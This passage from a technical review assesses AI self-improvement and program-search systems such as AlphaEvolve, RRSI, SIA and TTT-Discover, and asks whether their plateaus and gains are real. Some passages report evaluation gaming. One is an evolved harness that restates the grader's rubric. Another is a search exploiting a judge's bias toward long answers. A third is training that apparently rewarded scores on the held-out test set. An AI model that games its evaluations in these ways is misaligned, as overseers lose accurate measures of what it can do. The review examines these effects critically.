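| AlphaEvolve, quick run | 0.8962 |
| Two mathematicians using gradient-based methods | 0.9016 |
| AlphaEvolve, longer run | 0.961 |

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer only after seeing the rival result. Within hours, it also arrived at gradient-based methods that worked well, and it then found other methods to combine with them. The final score closes about 65% of the gap between the old record and 1, and the team expects a more finely divided function to score higher still. The team had stopped the quick run too early, so its score of 0.8962 could have been mistaken for the method's limit.

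Progress on the lowest-peak problem looks more like a real slowdown. Starting from a record of 1.5099, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve produced functions scoring 1.5053, 1.5040 and 1.5032, successive gains of 0.0046, 0.0013 and 0.0008. Another mathematician then tried a range of other optimisation methods and couldn't beat 1.5032. The best proven lower limit is 1.28, so there may still be room for improvement.

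Other searches stalled until people gave them new information. One was for a difference basis, a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, so this set scores 16/6, or 2.667, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for a known family of sets.

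Sometimes a much smaller hint was enough. One problem asked for a set in a q×q grid that leaves out as many points as possible, and AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points exists, without explaining how to construct one, and it eventually found several. For q around 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million points instead of fewer than 100,000. The model could evidently already construct these sets, so the earlier plateau was far below what it could achieve.

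### Whether a simpler search does as well

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether program search needs an evolutionary algorithm. One baseline samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The other samples a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and samples another batch. Neither favours high-scoring programs as parents for new ones.

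They compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine problems from Novikov and colleagues' paper. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompt and $20 per problem. The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The table shows results for five of the nine problems and the best results known before AlphaEvolve.

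| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Lowest peak (lower is better) | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Packing circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6359 | 2.6360 | 2.632 | 2.6359 |
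| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

On the first three problems in the table, all the $20 methods did worse than the best earlier human results, while AlphaEvolve set new records. So the experiment shows that simple methods can match ShinkaEvolve on a small budget, but not that they could have produced AlphaEvolve's best results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and either could explain its lead. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the runs are expensive.

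Gideoni and colleagues expect similar results with larger budgets. They cite a later study in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Novikov and colleagues' result that AlphaEvolve did worse when it couldn't build on earlier programs, because the batch method builds on earlier programs too. Elaborate selection of which programs to build on seems to add little, at least at this budget.

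Other groups have reproduced much of AlphaEvolve's performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With equal budgets, it beat ShinkaEvolve and another open version, OpenEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems, so search design may still matter somewhat.

Outside mathematics, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 difficult scheduling and routing-style optimisation tasks. The batch method also beat a specialised system in 6 of 10 machine learning competitions.

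Results were less encouraging when Gideoni and colleagues used three search methods, including independent sampling, to design scaffolds that would help GPT-4.1 nano answer contest mathematics questions. On the final test, every scaffold they found did worse than a majority vote among the model's answers. The searches had scored each candidate on too few questions and picked ones that did well by chance. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten. When scoring is this noisy, scores can keep rising during a search even if the agents aren't improving.

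### How much the people contribute

On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, every method in the comparison stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs searched a wider class of functions that were also easier to optimise. All three of their methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation improved the record by a further 0.0039, about 20 times the 0.0002 gained by the original search.

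The stall at 0.3521 therefore came from how people had set up the problem. A stronger model or a better search would probably not have helped much as long as the programs could return only the original class of functions.

Advice in the prompt also affects results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Georgiev and colleagues likewise report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

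The scorer's design can also make a search much easier. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but this gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together. A score based on the distances between them led to better results in less time.

Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide it towards valid solutions. This may be because mathematicians often start with a precise quantity to maximise, while people in other fields first have to work out what they want.

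### What stays the same from one problem to the next

AlphaEvolve has continued to produce new results. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a search for unusual networks that help establish how hard certain problems are for computers. Earlier computer searches had found examples with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found some with as many as 163.

Google DeepMind says in a May progress report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), that it now regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips. It credits AlphaEvolve with finding better rules for managing computer caches in two days, a job that used to take people months. The company also says AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of electricity-grid problems for which a trained model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. These are the company's claims about its own product.

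The 2026 results are also weak evidence about a frozen model. Google DeepMind doesn't specify which Gemini models produced them, and Google released several stronger models that year, so some of the continued progress may come from retraining. The original results are better evidence because AlphaEvolve got them with two named models. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover don't test a frozen model, because they train the model during the search.

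Even with a frozen model, a search like this could keep producing results as long as people supply suitable problems. But solving one problem does not generally make AlphaEvolve better at solving the next. Its results add up like interest on the single bond in Yudkowsky's example, which accumulates without raising the earning rate. The faster training of Gemini is a partial exception because a later Gemini model could run the search, but that improvement would come from changed weights.

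In AlphaEvolve, the model can suggest instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions alongside the programs. Turning this feature off made results worse on matrix multiplication. The test doesn't show whether instructions evolved for one problem would help on another.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use two agents that both run on a frozen DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One edits the code of an optimisation program, which includes a small neural network that the system trains from scratch each time. The other rewrites the first agent's prompts and its own. Starting from a simple template, the system ran for 100 steps in each of three areas of optimisation, and they report that it beat recent human-designed programs in all three. This doesn't show that rewriting the prompts helped, because a search with fixed prompts might have beaten those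 programs too.

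## Telling a real plateau from noise, small budgets and exhausted benchmarks

Most of the systems described so far report the best score found up to each point in a run. A curve of these scores can rise even when no version of the agent is better than the first, and it can flatten while the agent is still improving.

### A rising curve with no improvement

Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on 60 tasks. A single agent's score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 points. If the search always reports the best score so far, luck alone produces this curve on average.

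| Agents tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 40 | 64% |
| 80 | 66% |

The curve looks like fast early progress followed by a plateau. The search would also find a new best score about four times. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* proves this more generally. If none of N proposals is better than the starting agent, the loop still accepts 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1) of them on average, which is 4.2 for 99 proposals. The final agent's average gain on a fresh test would be zero.

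The proof assumes that each agent's luck is independent. The effect is smaller when most tasks are easy or impossible for every agent. If all 80 agents always solve 20 of the 60 tasks, never solve another 20 and have an even chance on each of the rest, the standard error is 3.7 points and the best score comes out near 59%.

Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%. If 80 agents each had a true score of 20%, the best would be expected to score about 33% on 60 tasks, and the system tests its leading versions on 140 more. The gaps of two or three points between many rival search methods could easily be luck, though.

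*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a rule for accepting changes that accounts for repeated testing on the same tasks. The user picks an error level. If it is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change is a real improvement. In live experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. The final agents under REUSE performed about as well as those from the best alternatives.

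Fresh tasks don't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the one that guided the search. Suppose a run's edits exploit a judge's bias toward long answers, inflating the run's scores by 10 points. If the final grader has half that bias, it overstates the gain by 5 points. *Auditing the Product* cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while their accuracy, checked against hidden correct answers, stayed the same.

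### Harnesses that fit one benchmark

A gain can also be real but limited to the benchmark that guided the search. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) had several methods improve the same harness on one benchmark, then ran the resulting harnesses unchanged on others. The main comparison used a frozen Claude Opus 4.8, and the search used 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The other three benchmarks cover various kinds of professional work.

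| Search method | Tasks used in the search | Held-out legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI without its safeguards | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| Test-Time Harness Evolution | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
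| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method gained about two points on the held-out legal tasks, so testing only on held-out tasks from that benchmark would have missed the differences that appeared on the other benchmarks. A flat curve on the tasks used in the search can also mislead, since RRSI gained only 1.1 points on those tasks but 3.9 on the other benchmarks.

The finished harnesses help explain the difference. Meta-Harness had written a compulsory 730-word work method for itself. It starts with a warning that the agent's file will be graded against a strict item-by-item rubric, then lists points to cover for each item, such as citations and recommended fixes. It names no task, but it more or less restates the marking scheme. Test-Time Harness Evolution had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, including about 1,000 that apply only to documents with tracked changes. On benchmarks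 without such documents, those 1,000 words only take up context.

RRSI tries to prevent this with several restrictions on the search:

- A proposal can combine up to three or four edits in early rounds but only one by the end, which makes it easier to see which edit helped.
- The system records every edit it has tested. If three rounds bring no gain beyond the noise, it reserves one proposal for a part of the harness that it hasn't yet changed.
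- Before any scoring, a model reads the proposed code and rejects anything specific to the benchmark, such as task names or answers.
- Scoring the unchanged starting harness several times measures the noise. A new version can't fall below the best score so far by more than that amount.
- A version may use many more tokens only if it scores much higher. The system also marks parts of the harness for deletion if they haven't recently helped.

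On the legal tasks, RRSI tested 32 candidates over 20 rounds and kept four edits. These edits mainly make the agent check its finished file, for example by looking for figures that appear in the source documents but not in its answer.

The largest gain on tasks used in a search was 14.1 points, which raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 64.6% to 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Part of that gap may come from the different kind of work and the higher starting score of 76.8%, rather than from overfitting. On benchmarks outside the search, the largest gain in the main runs was 4.7 points, on JobBench. RRSI also gained 4.3 points on engineering problems graded by a simulator, so its improvement wasn't just a matter of producing answers that model judges favor.

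When Xia and colleagues repeated every search in their main experiment, the average score on the three other professional benchmarks was 43.7. But the improved harness used 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting one, so extra computation may account for some of the gain.

### The same budget without a search

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching for a better harness beats simply retrying. They ran Agentic Harness Engineering for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one attempt per task in each round, and compared it with an unchanged agent that made five attempts at each task. Averaged over three models, the unchanged agent solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, and the evolving agent solved 79.0%. With a single attempt, the evolved harness scored 69.7% and the starting harness 67.6%.

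They also tested whether the improvements carry over to new tasks, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the search.

Retrying isn't a full substitute for a better harness, because it multiplies the compute needed for every future task and requires tests to identify the right attempt. The results suggest that some published gains on Terminal-Bench come from extra attempts or from fitting the harness to its tasks, but they are weaker evidence of a plateau. Five rounds is a short search, and in the run by Lin and colleagues the largest jump came in round 8. Ten tasks are too few to choose a harness reliably, and a final test of 34 tasks, run twice, could miss a gain of several points.

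### How long a flat stretch has to be

If one round in ten brings an improvement, ten rounds in a row will bring none about 35% of the time. More generally, suppose each round has the same chance of an improvement. After n rounds without one, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a series of rounds with no improvement, the 95% upper limit on the chance of improvement per round is 78% for two rounds, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. The two flat rounds at the end of Lin and colleagues' run are therefore compatible with an improvement in three rounds out of four. The calculation assumes that the test is precise enough to detect an improvement when one occurs.

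Even a hundred rounds without improvement might show only that one line of search has got stuck, as happened with the greedy version of GEPA. Restarting from an earlier version of the agent, or from scratch, can test this. If several independent searches stop at about the same score, the model or the benchmark is a more likely cause than bad luck in one search.

Few studies provide that evidence. *Auditing the Product* examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and only 22% reran the whole loop and tested the results of at least two runs. An AI assistant did much of the classifying. Among the studies in a random sample that a human also classified, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

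### Benchmarks with little left to measure

An agent that scores 95% on 89 tasks fails four or five of them. Halving its failure rate would add 2.5 points, about the standard error of its score, so even a big improvement in reliability might be indistinguishable from noise.

Some of the remaining tasks may also be impossible to pass as written. According to Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes repairs to 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks. The faults included changes in outside software the tasks relied on, unsuitable resource limits and instructions that didn't match the tests. Lin and colleagues used the unrepaired version, on which GPT-5.4 scored 69.7% with the starting harness. Wang and colleagues measured about 75% with the same model and harness on the repaired version. Other settings may have differed, but repairing the benchmark seems to have raised the score by nearly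 as much as ten rounds of rewriting the harness.

A faulty scorer can limit an agent's score by itself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program for SWE-bench Lite because the official one doesn't score after each round. Before using it, they ran it on 50 patches known to be correct, and it rejected 23 of them, so a perfect agent would have scored 54%. They traced the failures to five faults in their program, fixed the two that affected several tasks and assembled a new set of tasks that the program could score properly.

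Harness changes can look much more useful on a benchmark with more room to improve. In ARC-AGI-3, agents play games whose rules they have to discover, and they are scored on their efficiency compared with a human's. Wang and colleagues gave agents 2,000 actions per game and let some of them write their own notes, skills and tools as they played. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when the agent could change only its memory, and 77.5 when it could change everything. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2.

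Each harness was for one game, so part of the gain comes from knowledge of that game rather than from a better general agent. The room for improvement also depends on the model. VISTA, the version that changes only its memory, reportedly gets perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. If so, letting that model change the rest of the harness could not raise the score, however useful the changes were.

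### When only the hard tasks remain

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues come closest to measuring the shrinking gains their theorem predicts. In their experiment with 55 SWE-bench Lite tasks, each agent had four rounds to revise its patch, and the score was the share of tests that passed. The table shows the average gain in the best score so far.

| Model | Round 1 to 2 | Round 2 to 3 | Round 3 to 4 |
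|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The gains shrink, but two problems with the experiment could produce this pattern even without a ceiling. The average covers all tasks, so each solved task counts as zero gain in every later round. The loop also stopped working on a task once the agent solved it, so later rounds attempted only tasks the agent had so far failed.

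The added zeros don't explain the whole decline. When they are removed by counting only the attempts that could still improve, 42% of Sonnet's attempts improved in the second round, 36% in the third and 22% in the fourth. For Haiku, the shares were 16%, 7% and 9%.

The remaining tasks do get harder, though, and this alone can produce a similar curve. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of solving each task in each round, 60% for half of the tasks and 10% for the other half. It solves 35% of the tasks in the first round. In the next three rounds, although the agent is just as capable, it solves 25%, 18% and 14% of those still unsolved, because mostly hard tasks are left.

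Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of those with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines added or deleted fell as the session went on. On average, each commit was about 23% smaller than the one before. But they also found a decline of about 14% per commit in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People usually make large changes first and then polish them, so shrinking edits are weak evidence that an agent has reached a limit.

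### Testing for a ceiling

These problems suggest the following protocol for a run that seems to have levelled off:

1. Run known-correct solutions through the scorer, and repair or remove any task on which they fail.
2. Set aside two final tests that the search never uses, one from the same benchmark and one from a different benchmark.
3. Give an unchanged agent the same total budget for retrying, measured in tokens or money.
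4. Run the same search with edits that can't help, to see how far luck alone raises the best score.
5. Repeat the whole search several times from the same start and report the spread.
6. Extend the flat runs, and restart some of them from earlier versions.
7. At regular intervals, test the agent on one fixed set of tasks, including those it has already solved, and record both pass@1 and coverage.

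If pass@1 rises while coverage stays the same, the scaffold has probably made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. A real limit becomes much more likely if both stop rising in long, repeated runs on a benchmark where better results are known to be possible.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that tests one fixed model with four scaffolds in turn. The results could help show whether the scaffold sets that limit.

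| Scaffold | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| S0 | Write patches without tools |
| S1 | Run tests |
| S2 | Run tests and search the code |
| S3 | Do all this, and write new tools that it keeps for later rounds |

Every scaffold would run on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, and the agent would keep working after a success. They predict that gains will shrink and coverage will level off under S0, S1 and S2, with coverage levelling off higher under scaffolds that extend the agent's reach. The plateau itself could rise during a run only under S3. If coverage were the same under all four scaffolds, their hypothesis that scaffolds extend reach would fail, at least for these scaffolds. It would also fail if gains shrank in the same way under every scaffold, as they do for human programmers.

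Nobody has run this experiment yet, and higher coverage would not necessarily mean that the agent could solve new tasks. If a new tool raises an agent's chance of solving a task from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 63%, even though it could already solve the task occasionally. In practice, that may be just as valuable as being able to solve new tasks.

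The step from S2 to S3 matters most for self-improvement, since people supply the tools in the earlier scaffolds. A useful extra control would be to give the tools an S3 agent wrote to a fresh S2 agent that can't write its own. If the S2 agent's coverage on new tasks matched the S3 agent's, the tools would explain the gain. If its coverage was lower, the ability to keep making new tools would matter too.

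## Comparing gains from the scaffold with gains from the model

When an agent levels off, a researcher can learn more about the cause by changing the scaffold and the model one at a time. If a new scaffold raises the score of the same frozen model, the old scaffold was limiting the score. If scaffold edits have stopped helping and training the model then raises the score, the model may have been the limit. But further scaffold search might have raised the score just as much, so a fair test must give that search the same resources as the training.

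### Training the model once scaffold edits stall

In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues tested an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is the improver. It reads the agent's logs and either rewrites the scaffold or trains the agent's model, choosing the training method itself. Training changes only a LoRA adapter. In all three tests, the improver began with scaffold edits and switched to training when the score stopped rising.

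One test, LawBench, is to identify which of 191 charges fits a description of a Chinese criminal case. In another, the agent writes a fast GPU kernel for TriMul, an operation used to predict protein structures. The denoising test is to fill in missing counts of RNA molecules in single cells.

| Task | Initial scaffold | After scaffold edits | After training as well | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
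| LawBench accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Kernel running time in microseconds (lower is better) | about 14,250 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Denoising score (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training builds "the domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil", but their denoising result suggests otherwise. The scaffold search tuned the settings of MAGIC, an existing denoising method, and stalled almost exactly at MAGIC's earlier record. The first trained version then added two lines of code that round every estimate to a whole number no lower than zero, which the scaffold search had never proposed. Counts of molecules are always whole numbers, and one sentence in the prompt would probably have got the frozen model to round the estimates. The search's failure to find this improvement doesn't show that the model was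 incapable of it.

The kernel result has a similar problem. The finished kernel runs just as fast if someone restores the model's original weights. Training helped the system find a better program, but the frozen model might also have found it with a better search.

Even the scaffold-only score of 50.0% on LawBench involved some training. The agent's code fitted a conventional text classifier to labelled cases, while the language model stayed frozen. If a scaffold gain is strictly defined to exclude training other models, this score isn't purely a scaffold gain.

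### Unequal budgets and conflicting figures

Hebbar and colleagues didn't report a run that used the training resources to continue the scaffold search instead, so the 20-point gain on LawBench combines the effects of training and a longer search. They also didn't report training without the scaffold edits.

The LawBench score may be too high as well. During training, the model wrote classification scripts, and the system ran each one on the test cases. If the resulting accuracy was the reward, as it seems to have been, the test set was no longer held out. Luck alone can't explain the whole 20-point gain, because picking the best of 10,000 equally accurate scripts on 913 cases would inflate the score by only about 6 points. But repeated training against the same cases could have fitted the model to them in other ways. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the scaffold and the weights both adapt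 to one verifier, so the pair can score well on it and still be fragile.

*SIA-W* (2026), the version of the work on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives different figures. Training adds 16 points on LawBench rather than 20 and cuts the kernel's running time by 19% rather than 92%, while the denoising gain is about the same. If the trained kernel was equally fast in both versions, the frozen model's best kernel took about 1,260 microseconds in the ICML version and 12,483 in the other. A plateau that differs tenfold between versions is poor evidence of what the model can do.

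### The same search with frozen and trained weights

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using the same model and the same TriMul kernel. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, and the system then updates a LoRA adapter. A run costs about $500.

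Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but setting a record takes only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how much more the best attempts count. At β = 2, an attempt that scores one point higher than another counts about 7.4 times as much. The system adjusts β during the run. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to the best results and those it has rarely tried.

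Yuksekgonul and colleagues then switched these parts off. Every version made 25,600 attempts. The table shows the running time of each version's fastest kernel in microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained model | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training helped a great deal, but only when the search also built on earlier solutions. Building on them with a frozen model cut the kernel's running time by 61%, while training alone cut it by only 1%. Doing both cut it by 78% and produced a kernel faster than the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds.

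The frozen model's results stopped improving during its run, while the trained model's continued to improve. Since both made the same number of attempts, this is better evidence than *SIA* provides that the weights had become the limit. The budgets still weren't equal, because training takes extra computation. The trained model's advantage also depends on the training method. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model to raise its average reward instead, the best kernel took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than the frozen model's. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

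The search with frozen weights also produced a kernel about six times as fast as the one *SIA* had reached when its scaffold edits stopped yielding improvements. The prompts and starting code differed, but both used the same model and optimized the same operation. *SIA*'s plateau on the kernel was therefore almost certainly a limit of its search rather than of the model.

On other problems, the trained model's lead varied a lot. In this table, all but the last column come from gpt-oss-120b with 25,600 attempts.

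| Problem | Frozen, independent attempts | Frozen, evolutionary search | Trained | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| Lowest peak (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Flat-topped overlap (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Denoising error on blood cells (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

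The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal halves so that no difference between a number in one half and a number in the other occurs too often. On this problem, independent attempts by the frozen model were enough to beat AlphaEvolve's record. On denoising, the frozen search made most of the improvement over the earlier method. On the lowest-peak problem, though, training improved on the score of about 1.503 at which AlphaEvolve had stalled.

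The evolutionary search, OpenEvolve, used prompts that grew so long that many of the model's responses hit the length limit and were cut off. A search with shorter prompts and a frozen model might have come closer to the trained model. On the flat-topped problem, AlphaEvolve's result with frozen Gemini models remained the record.

### When the frozen model gets more rounds

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave the frozen model more rounds than the trained one. Their search was similar to AlphaEvolve's but used two much smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each round produced 512 new programs. The scores below are averages over three runs, with the number of rounds in brackets.

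| Model and problem | Trained | Frozen, same rounds | Frozen, more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, circle packing (higher is better) | 2.350 (200) | 2.027 (200) | 2.099 (600) |
| 1.5B, matrix problem (higher is better) | 0.481 (100) | 0.326 (100) | 0.492 (300) |
| 8B, matrix problem (higher is better) | 0.570 (65) | 0.550 (65) | 0.552 (100) |
| 8B, a third overlap problem (lower is better) | 1.521 (65) | 1.550 (65) | 1.549 (100) |

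The matrix problem is to arrange the values 1 and −1 in a grid so that its determinant is as large as possible. With the 8B model, 35 extra rounds barely helped the frozen search, which looks like a plateau that training can raise. The evidence from the 1.5B model is less clear, because tripling its rounds on the matrix problem raised the frozen average slightly above the trained one, although the best single result still came from training. That average is an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that training consistently beat the frozen model.

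Wang and colleagues also found that the search can cause a plateau. When it stored only 70 programs, a common setting, extra rounds eventually added very little. Storing up to 10,000 allowed further progress with the same frozen model.

Training also made the 1.5B model somewhat better at searching in general, whereas a record that AlphaEvolve finds usually doesn't help its next search. Wang and colleagues took the model that had trained on circle packing, froze it again, and ran it on problems it hadn't trained on. On average it beat the original model, and it often matched or beat models trained on those problems. Learning the output format doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a model trained with rewards for correct formatting alone did no better than the untrained one.

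A newer design trains only part of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a small model that learns during the search and proposes high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the solutions. Training the small model takes less compute than adapting the larger one. An auditor who checked only the larger model would find its weights unchanged, even though the search still depended on training.

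### One model under two harnesses

Changing only the scaffold can still make a very large difference to a current model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's Provider Adapter, at the best reasoning setting for each.

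In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter run did better than the standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. On the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

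An earlier OpenAI model also gained from keeping its reasoning. It scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with similar features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Together, the results allow a rough comparison of gains from the scaffold with gains from the model.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
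|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The better harness added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The newer model added 55 points in the standard harness and 62 in the better one. On this benchmark, changing the model raised the score more than changing the harness, though a team that could change only the harness would still have gained a lot. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran one of the four tests itself and the better harness may not have been identical for both models.

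Some of the harness gain comes from removing a handicap. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general settings of this kind fair, as long as every customer can use them and the developer didn't build them for the benchmark. The AI company Prime Intellect also claims 95.5% for its Prime Agent. Neither result shows self-improvement. OpenAI designed the adapter's features, and Astra didn't rewrite them between games. Prime Agent's score is for a finished agent, and doesn't show that the agent improved itself to get there or that it could produce a better successor.

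*MetaRSI / RSI2* has a smaller but more relevant result. Six frontier models each rewrote their own harness, with no other model proposing or judging the changes, and all six improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Two of them started at 83.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 84.5% (Claude Opus 5), so even a 5.6-point gain would remove about a third of their failures. These results are evidence, at least on this benchmark, against a possibility the paper raises, that scaffold edits only repair weaknesses of mid-sized models. Other searches on Terminal-Bench have shown that such gains may partly come from extra attempts or from a harness that fits the benchmark's tasks.

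A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without much effect on how many it solves. In *HELIX* (2026), the best single harness solved 52 of 100 tasks, but 79 were solved by at least one harness in the collection. Part of that difference must come from having more attempts. To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers would need to give the best harness as many attempts as the whole collection had.

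### Whether stronger models gain more

A stronger model should be better at designing a scaffold, but it also makes fewer of the mistakes that a scaffold can fix. This may explain why studies disagree about which models gain more.

Improvements that a model designs itself seem to work better when the model is stronger. Zelikman and colleagues' self-editing improver got better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it worked. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, with a strong model this beat procedures that people had laid out in advance, but with a medium-strength model it did worse than them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues see this as what their ceiling argument predicts, with scaffold changes helping only as far as the frozen model allows. But the medium model may be bad at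 designing the process. Giving the medium model the process that the strong model designed would help separate the two explanations.

Weaker models often gain more than stronger ones when given a finished scaffold. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the harness that GPT-5.4 evolved raised the small DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 10 points, more than it raised GPT-5.4's own. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, where keeping the model's reasoning helped Astra slightly more than the weaker Sol. A model that works out a game's rules correctly loses more useful work when the harness discards its reasoning.

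A stronger model can also level off earlier than a weaker one. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with gpt-oss-120b on engineering problems, using the same three search methods for both. Claude ranked higher on average with every method, but with two of them gpt-oss-120b made more improvements late in the run and had shorter plateaus. Claude had found good solutions early and had less left to find. A longer plateau is therefore weak evidence that a model has a lower ceiling.

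### Whether new models make old scaffolds unnecessary

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common scale for comparing scaffolds with models. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement as a given prompt, tool or scaffold. They estimated that many such additions matched a severalfold increase in training compute. These estimates concern much older models, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

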